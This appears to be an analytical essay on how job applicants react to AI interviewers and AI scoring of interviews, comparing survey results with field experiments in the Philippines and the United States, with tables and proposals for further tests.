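Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had participants face something closer to a real loss. They told Mechanical Turk workers that the site was testing an algorithm to decide who received a "Masters" qualification, which gives workers access to better-paid tasks. The workers submitted their identification numbers, supposedly so that the algorithm could examine their past work. The researchers then told them that they had passed or failed, but assigned these results at random and revealed this only at the end.

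The 579 workers whose answers were analyzed then rated the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale. Those who had failed rated it about one point lower than those who had passed. That gap was more than twice the effect of learning that the algorithm made far more mistakes about some groups than others, for example 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men.

About half the workers passed, a much higher success rate than most job applicants have. If only 10% had passed and the one-point difference had stayed the same, the average rating would have been about 0.4 points lower. A study that doesn't tell participants their result, or that passes half of them, could therefore make a selective process look fairer than real applicants would find it.

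But this doesn't show that people objected to the algorithm itself, because no group received a decision made only by humans. Workers might have been just as annoyed if a person had failed them. The experiment did partly test this by telling some workers that the algorithm made the final decision and others that staff would consider its decision case by case. If people especially resent rejection by a machine, failing should have lowered the rating more when the algorithm decided alone. Instead, failing lowered it by about 0.4 points more when staff were involved, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

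For a related reason, the researchers who studied the friend's interview left out its outcome. They cited a 2004 review by Hausknecht, Day and Thomas on how outcomes affect applicants' reactions, and did not want those effects to obscure the difference between the interviewers. Omitting the outcome makes the comparison clearer, but it also removes the moment when a real applicant is most likely to object.

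None of these experiments put paid participants and genuine applicants through the same interview. An employer could run this comparison fairly easily by randomly assigning human and AI interviewers within each group and asking both groups the same questions before and after they learned the result. If real stakes strengthen objections to AI in particular, the difference between objections to AI and human interviewers should be larger among the genuine applicants.

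### Reasons to expect the opposite

Controlled studies also remove features of real evaluation that would make people object less. The most important is that objecting has consequences. A survey respondent can say she would never apply to a company that uses AI without having to give up a job.

Suppose an applicant dislikes AI interviews enough to pay $20 to avoid one, and the job she wants is worth $5,000 more to her than her next best option. In a survey, no job depends on her answer, so she will say she prefers a human interviewer. In a real application, her choice also depends on how she expects the AI to affect her chances of getting the job.

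| What she expects from the AI interview | Value of the change in her chances | Value after subtracting her dislike | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point better | +$50 | +$30 | AI |
| No difference | $0 | −$20 | Human |
| One percentage point worse | −$50 | −$70 | Human |

When a real job is at stake, an applicant's beliefs about her chances matter more. This does not always strengthen her objection to being evaluated by AI, because an applicant who expects a recruiter to be prejudiced against her may have a strong reason to choose the AI.

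Imagined scenarios also tend to leave out practical benefits. A quicker interview matters much more to someone who has rent to pay than to someone filling in a questionnaire.

Unfamiliarity could inflate objections too. Respondents who have never spoken to an AI interviewer may imagine one that is colder or clumsier than the real thing. Some participants in *Skin-Deep Bias* were surprised by how natural the conversation felt. Most participants found AI acceptable for hiring after three minutes with the avatar, whereas most Americans in the Pew survey said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring. But the two studies asked different people different questions, and people who agree to an AI interview probably dislike the idea less to begin with, so the contrast is only weak evidence.

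In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) point out that many earlier studies told participants little about a system beyond its name. In two experiments with 397 and 622 people, they changed only the name, using terms such as "computer program", "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. Survey responses may therefore be partly a reaction to a word. This makes surveys less reliable, but it doesn't show that they overstate objections, because a reassuring name can just as easily hide a problem.

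Some of these studies used older technology, which is another reason for caution. The avatar in *Skin-Deep Bias* took between two and seven seconds to reply in the researchers' pilot tests, and the computer-generated interviewer in the German studies was older still. Complaints about awkward conversation may have little relevance to the agents that employers can buy at the end of 2026, though complaints that no person was listening would still apply.

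### What the argument establishes

The argument gives a reason not to infer the strength of real objections directly from controlled studies. But it doesn't show that these studies generally understate objections, because they also leave out the benefits of AI evaluation and the drawbacks of refusing it, both of which could make people object less. Without measurements from real use, nobody can say which omissions have the larger effect.

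The argument that controlled studies understate objections is more convincing for particular people and particular objections. These studies probably miss some of the anger of rejected applicants, although much of that anger might be the same if a human had made the decision. They probably also understate the concerns of people who know that an employer will keep and reuse their interviews, and they recruit too few people who would refuse to speak to an AI at all. The laboratory follow-up adds some evidence that people who go through an automated interview notice a lack of respect that observers overlook.

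Although controlled studies may understate people's objections, surveys probably overstate how many applicants would refuse an AI interview for a job they want, because respondents lose nothing by saying they would refuse. Applicants who go ahead may still object, so a high completion rate would not refute the argument that studies understate objections when refusing means losing the job. It would be much stronger evidence against the argument if real applicants chose the AI when they could have a human interviewer without hurting their chances.

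## What field experiments and real deployments show

In spring 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions gave thousands of applicants in the Philippines a similar choice, and most chose the AI. This was part of a field experiment, which randomly assigns people to different treatment within a process that has real consequences. In another field experiment, an employer asked American applicants to record an interview, and about 60% never did. The applicants in the two experiments were reacting to different things, so the results don't contradict each other.

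### A voice agent in the Philippines

The firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs between March 7 and June 7, 2025. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, which is good local pay for the skills required. Jabarian and Henkel analysed the 67,056 eligible applications. A computer had randomly assigned 40,103 of them to the voice agent Anna AI, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), dates from March 6 and describes the same three groups, so the researchers chose this comparison before seeing the results.

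About a quarter of the applicants walked into a recruitment centre, where they either met a recruiter in person or spoke to the agent by phone. The others applied online and had their interview by phone.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Accepted the offer, among those who got one | 93.64% | 92.14% |
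| Would recommend the firm to a friend (1 to 10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The first three rows count everyone in each group, including people who hung up or never finished the interview. The AI group had about one extra offer for every 97 applicants, whereas offers should have fallen if many good applicants had walked away from the agent. The small difference in how many people accepted their offers could easily be due to chance.

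The AI group probably received more offers because its interviews covered more topics. The agent covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters may also have been more lenient towards people they had not interviewed themselves, since they gave the AI's interviews more middling scores and fewer low ones. But if leniency were the only cause, people hired from the AI group should have left sooner. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group were still employed after a month.

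In about 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the conversation because they were unwilling to speak to an AI, and in another 7% the agent broke down. These figures come from a language model that sorted the transcripts into types. It counted applicants as averse to AI only if they said so, and the 5% therefore excludes anyone who hung up without explaining.

The satisfaction figures come from a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed. People who had quit the AI interview were probably less likely to answer. Respondents rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair and stressful, but found the AI interview less natural. Jabarian and Henkel randomly varied whether the survey arrived straight after the interview or after the hiring decision, and found no evidence that the timing changed the answers. The good ratings therefore don't seem to have come only from people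 still hoping for an offer.

There were 62 reports of discrimination among the 1,880 people in the AI interviewer group and 22 among the 368 in the human interviewer group. The difference is large but rests on few reports. If the interviewer made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The reports reflect what applicants felt, not how the interviewers treated them. Even so, the difference suggests that some people may feel safer with an AI interviewer.

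A human recruiter made every hiring decision in all three groups, and the agent told applicants this at the start of the call. Applicants who think a person should take responsibility for rejecting them therefore had little to object to. This makes the experiment much better evidence of how people react to being interviewed by an AI agent than of how they react to being judged by one.

### Why 78% chose the agent

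Among the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who had applied online and 69% in the recruitment centres.

The way the firm offered the choice probably raised the first figure. Applicants received the choice with their interview invitation. If they did not respond in time, the AI agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so some people chose the AI while already talking to it. The 69% is more striking because recruiters asked the applicants in the recruitment centres.

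Convenience is a likely reason, since the agent could call at any hour, including right after the invitation. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, the researchers also suggest that applicants may have expected the AI to be fairer and may have liked a more standardized interview. The experiment did not test these explanations against one another.

Approval of AI in general explains only part of the result. Among survey respondents who expected AI to benefit them at work, 77% chose the agent, but so did 65% of those who expected it to harm them. Many in the second group must have chosen it for practical reasons or because they had a low opinion of recruiters.

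Applicants who chose the AI agent hoping for a quick result may not have got one. Among people hired through the online route, the typical time from first contact to offer was 6.7 days with an AI interview and 2.6 days with a human one, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. Applicants could hardly have known this when choosing an interviewer, or that an employer might infer something about them from their choice, since those who picked the agent had slightly lower test scores.

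Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision still reports a 12% increase in offers and adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The 2025 version discloses that on August 1, 2025, after the study ended, Jabarian became Chief AI Economist at PSG, an unpaid advisory post, and renewed his research partnership with the firm for five years. It also states that the firm had no role in the analysis. Random assignment and advance registration limit how far this tie could affect the main results, but a replication by researchers with no link to the firm would still be valuable. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

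### Recorded interviews in the United States

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested something closer to being judged by AI. From April 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs (programmer, web designer and content creator) on behalf of an organisation. They received 3,296 applications and randomly assigned each applicant's next step.

Most of the applicants had to complete an *asynchronous interview*, in which a website shows the questions and the applicant records answers without a live interviewer. They had up to two minutes to answer each of the five questions.

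| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live interview with a person on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 2,535 | 40% |

The drop from 85% to 40% exaggerates the effect of the recorded format, because any interview takes more effort than a click. The live interview is a better comparison, though only 94 people were invited to one. Allowing for chance, the true completion rate for live interviews could be from about 59% to 77%, which is still well above 40%.

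The recorded format put off strong applicants too. Among people whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% confirmed their interest when that was all they had to do, but only 44% completed a recorded interview. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one.

Avery and colleagues tested four versions of the recorded interview. Two asked for video and two for audio only, and in each pair, the employer told one group of applicants that AI would evaluate their answers and the other that its hiring team would. Asking for video lowered completion by 6 points. Saying that AI would evaluate the answers lowered it by 3 points (p = 0.17). A difference at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the evaluator had no effect.

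This result rules out AI evaluation as the main reason so many people dropped out. Judging by the margin of error, its true effect is probably between a 7-point drop and a 1-point rise in completion, while the gap between live and recorded interviews was 28 points. Some people may still have objected to the AI. If the 3-point drop is real, about one in fourteen people who would otherwise have completed the interview stayed away because of the AI, which is close to the 5% who walked out on the Philippine agent.

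The 3-point difference may understate the objection to AI judges for another reason. Applicants had nobody to talk to in any of the four versions, so those who care most about being heard by a person may have dropped out whether a human or an AI was going to evaluate the recording. They would then not add to the difference between the human and AI versions.

### What people said they would do

To find out why recorded interviews put people off, Avery and colleagues also ran a scenario study with 606 Americans who had relevant skills and said they would apply for one of the advertised jobs if they were looking for work. Half imagined being invited to a recorded video interview, and half to a live one.

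| | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of completing it (0 to 10) | 8.77 | 8.01 |
| Fairness of the method (0 to 10) | 7.84 | 6.64 |
| Estimated share of applicants invited | 21% | 35% |

Participants thought the recorded interview was less fair. They also believed the employer had invited more people to it, so each person had a smaller chance of getting the job. They did not think it would take significantly more or less time and effort.

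These two beliefs can account for most of the difference in how likely people were to complete the interview. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of fairness goes with a rise of 0.38 in likelihood, and each extra percentage point of applicants invited goes with a fall of 0.011:

1.20 × 0.38 + 14 × 0.011 ≈ 0.46 + 0.15 = 0.61

That is about 80% of the 0.76-point gap, and perceived unfairness makes up three-quarters of it. The calculation assumes that the beliefs cause the reluctance, but some participants may have disliked recorded interviews for another reason and called them unfair because of it. Discomfort with new technology in general did not clearly predict reluctance.

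These two studies also offer a rare chance to compare imagined and real behaviour. The survey answers understated, rather than exaggerated, how many people would drop out. People rated their likelihood of completing a recorded interview at 8 out of 10, but only 40% of real applicants completed one. Avery and colleagues get closer to real behaviour by counting only participants who answered 9 or 10, which gives 47% for the recorded interview and 69% for the live one. But the original answers alone offered no obvious reason to choose that cut-off.

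Controlled studies can therefore underestimate how many people abandon an application, but abandoning one does not necessarily mean objecting to AI. An applicant may never record an interview because she puts it off, forgets or finds another job first. Even among applicants who only had to click a link, 15% did not click it.

### Whether the AI's scores were any good

The AI in this experiment was a commercial scoring tool that only rated transcripts. It asked no questions, so it was not an AI agent. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-scored interviews. Four professional recruiters also rated the interviews in the experiment. About a year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found profiles for around 80% of them.

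The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for an applicant who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average applicant and one who scored higher than 84% of the others. An asterisk marks results too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Outcome a year later | AI's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
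| Employed, among those unemployed when they applied | +7.9 | +1.2* |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2* |

In a model that included both scores, the AI's score still predicted who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' score added almost nothing. One reason may be that the recruiters formed an impression early. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first, while the AI's varied much more from answer to answer.

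The AI's score was still a weak predictor, explaining only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role. A new job is also an imperfect sign of ability. Many large employers use the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work partly because similar software scored them well elsewhere.

The recorded format put off more women than men, but the AI gave the women who completed it higher scores than the recruiters did. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's.

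### What job seekers report

Surveys of job seekers suggest more resistance than either experiment. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,950 active job seekers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Germany and Australia. *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that 63% of the American respondents had been through an AI interview, up 13 points in six months, but HR Dive gives 63% as the figure for all five countries combined. Both report that 38% had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and HR Dive specifies that this figure is for American respondents.

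The reasons American respondents gave are consistent with the experiment with recorded interviews. The most common, cited by 33%, was a pre-recorded video interview that AI scores with no human present. Fewer cited an interview led by AI (26%), about the same share as cited employers failing to disclose how they would use AI (27%) or AI monitoring during the interview (26%).

Of the American respondents, 19% wanted less AI in hiring. The others wanted the same amount or more, with conditions such as advance notice and the option of a human interviewer. Greenhouse's chief people officer, Sharawn Tipton, told Burleigh that candidates are reacting to "a feeling of being processed rather than considered". That may be right, but Greenhouse sells hiring software, so it has an interest in concluding that the problem is bad AI rather than AI itself.

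Some of the resentment may have little to do with AI. Burleigh reports that about 51% of people who completed an AI interview had never heard back or were still waiting, and notes that Greenhouse offered no comparison with human interviews.

General opinion polls cover something broader. In a 2023 Pew survey, two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions. They were reacting to AI that helps judge people, and many of them were not looking for work.

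For *Dehumanised by Design*, Pandey and Arora (2025) interviewed 30 applicants and recruitment practitioners in India. Applicants described anxiety, frustration and a sense of dehumanisation. They disliked strict time limits, could not ask for clarification and did not know how the software would assess their answers. The study deliberately focused on negative experiences, so it helps explain why some people object but cannot show how many do.

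### Why the results differ

| Setting | Who asks the questions | Who evaluates the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, choice of interviewer | Recruiter or AI agent | Recruiter | 78% chose the AI |
| Philippines, AI interviewer | AI agent | Recruiter | 5% ended the interview over the AI |
| US technology jobs, recorded | Nobody | Hiring team | About 44% completed it with audio, 39% with video |
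| US technology jobs, recorded | Nobody | AI | About 42% completed it with audio, 36% with video |
| Greenhouse survey | Varies | Varies | 38% of Americans had withdrawn at least once |

The recorded format seems to matter more than AI scoring. The Philippine agent replied to applicants and asked follow-up questions, but the American website did neither.

Completion rates for conversational AI interviews can also be low. Aka and colleagues invited 4,323 applicants for real jobs to an adaptive AI interview, and only 1,108 (about 26%) completed it. That interview took 30 to 40 minutes, two or three times as long as the Philippine one. The comparison did not include an equally long interview with a person, so it is unclear how much of the low completion rate came from dislike of AI and how much from unwillingness to spend the time.

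The Greenhouse figure also counts something different. The 5% in the Philippines is a share of interviews, while the 38% is a share of people who had withdrawn at any point in their job search. Suppose that an applicant has a 5% chance of walking out of each AI interview, independently of the others. After nine interviews, the chance that she has walked out at least once is

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

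Most respondents had probably not faced nine AI interviews, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But even if only a small share of people refuse any given interview, many can end up having refused at least once.

The labour market may matter too. Call centre work pays comparatively well in the Philippines, and applicants there often apply to several recruitment firms at once, which makes a quick interview attractive. Of the Americans who completed a recorded interview, 30% already had a full-time job. In the scenario study, however, participants who expected more interviews or higher pay elsewhere were no less willing to complete a recorded interview, which gives little support to the idea that Americans dropped out because they had other options.

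American job seekers choosing between imaginary hiring systems were 26 to 29 points more likely to choose a system if it involved a human. This is the hardest result to reconcile with real applicants' behavior, since telling them that AI would evaluate them lowered completion by only 3 points. Both can be true, because the survey respondents lost nothing by acting on a mild preference, while the real applicants could avoid the AI only by giving up the job.

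### Acceptance or acquiescence

An applicant who completes an AI interview may accept it or may only put up with it because she needs the job, and both count as successes in a completion rate. Zhao and Wei describe a similar problem with click and application rates on job sites, which depend on both what people prefer and what the site shows them.

The Philippine experiment allows a rough estimate of how many people acquiesced. Because the firm assigned applicants at random, the people who had to speak to the agent should have had much the same preferences as those who could choose. Among those with a choice, 22% picked a human. Among those without one, about 5% ended the interview because of the AI. The difference is

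22% − 5% = 17%.

About one applicant in six may therefore have gone through with an AI interview when she would have preferred a recruiter.

This estimate could be too high, because people can prefer a recruiter without objecting to an AI, and some who disliked the agent may have hung up without saying why. It could also be too low, because some applicants who objected to the AI may have chosen it to avoid waiting. In the recruitment centres, where recruiters were already in the building, 31% chose a human, compared with 18% of online applicants. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the difference is consistent with waiting discouraging people from asking for a human.

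Survey answers also show that objecting to AI hiring and being willing to withdraw from it are only partly related. Wang and colleagues asked respondents whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, and whether they would withdraw from such a process. People who doubted the employer's right were more likely to say they would withdraw, but the correlation was only −0.46. Differences in one answer account for about a fifth of the differences in the other, so many people could think the process is illegitimate and still go through with it.

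Other applicants cannot object because they do not know that AI is evaluating them, so their silence does not mean that they accept it, even reluctantly. About 13% of the same respondents were unsure whether AI had ever evaluated them, and 70% of the job seekers in the Greenhouse survey said that nobody had told them in advance that AI would evaluate them.

Employers and researchers could collect data that would separate the two.

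| Test | Result that suggests acceptance | Result that suggests acquiescence |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a human interview at the same time of day, and hide the choice from whoever makes the decision | Most people still choose the AI | Many more people choose the human |
| Randomly vary how long applicants must wait for a human | The wait hardly affects their choice | More people choose the human as the wait gets shorter |
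| Compare applicants who urgently need the job with those who do not | Both groups complete and rate the interview similarly | Those who need the job complete it more often but rate it worse |

The first test comes closest to giving people a free choice. The second would show how much of the agent's popularity depends on speed, and the third would show whether people stay in a process they dislike out of need. An independent organisation should collect the ratings, since applicants may not trust an employer's promise that complaints will not count against them. It should also include people who dropped out.

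The same tests would be more informative if researchers also varied who makes the decision. An employer could have the same AI agent conduct every interview, but truthfully tell some applicants that a recruiter will evaluate the transcript and others that an AI will score it first. The difference between the two groups in how many ask for a human would measure the objection to being judged by AI, separately from the objection to talking to one.

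PSG may already have data on whether people who have been through an AI interview would willingly do another. About 8% of its applicants applied more than once during the experiment, and some of them may have had to speak to the agent the first time but had a choice the second time.
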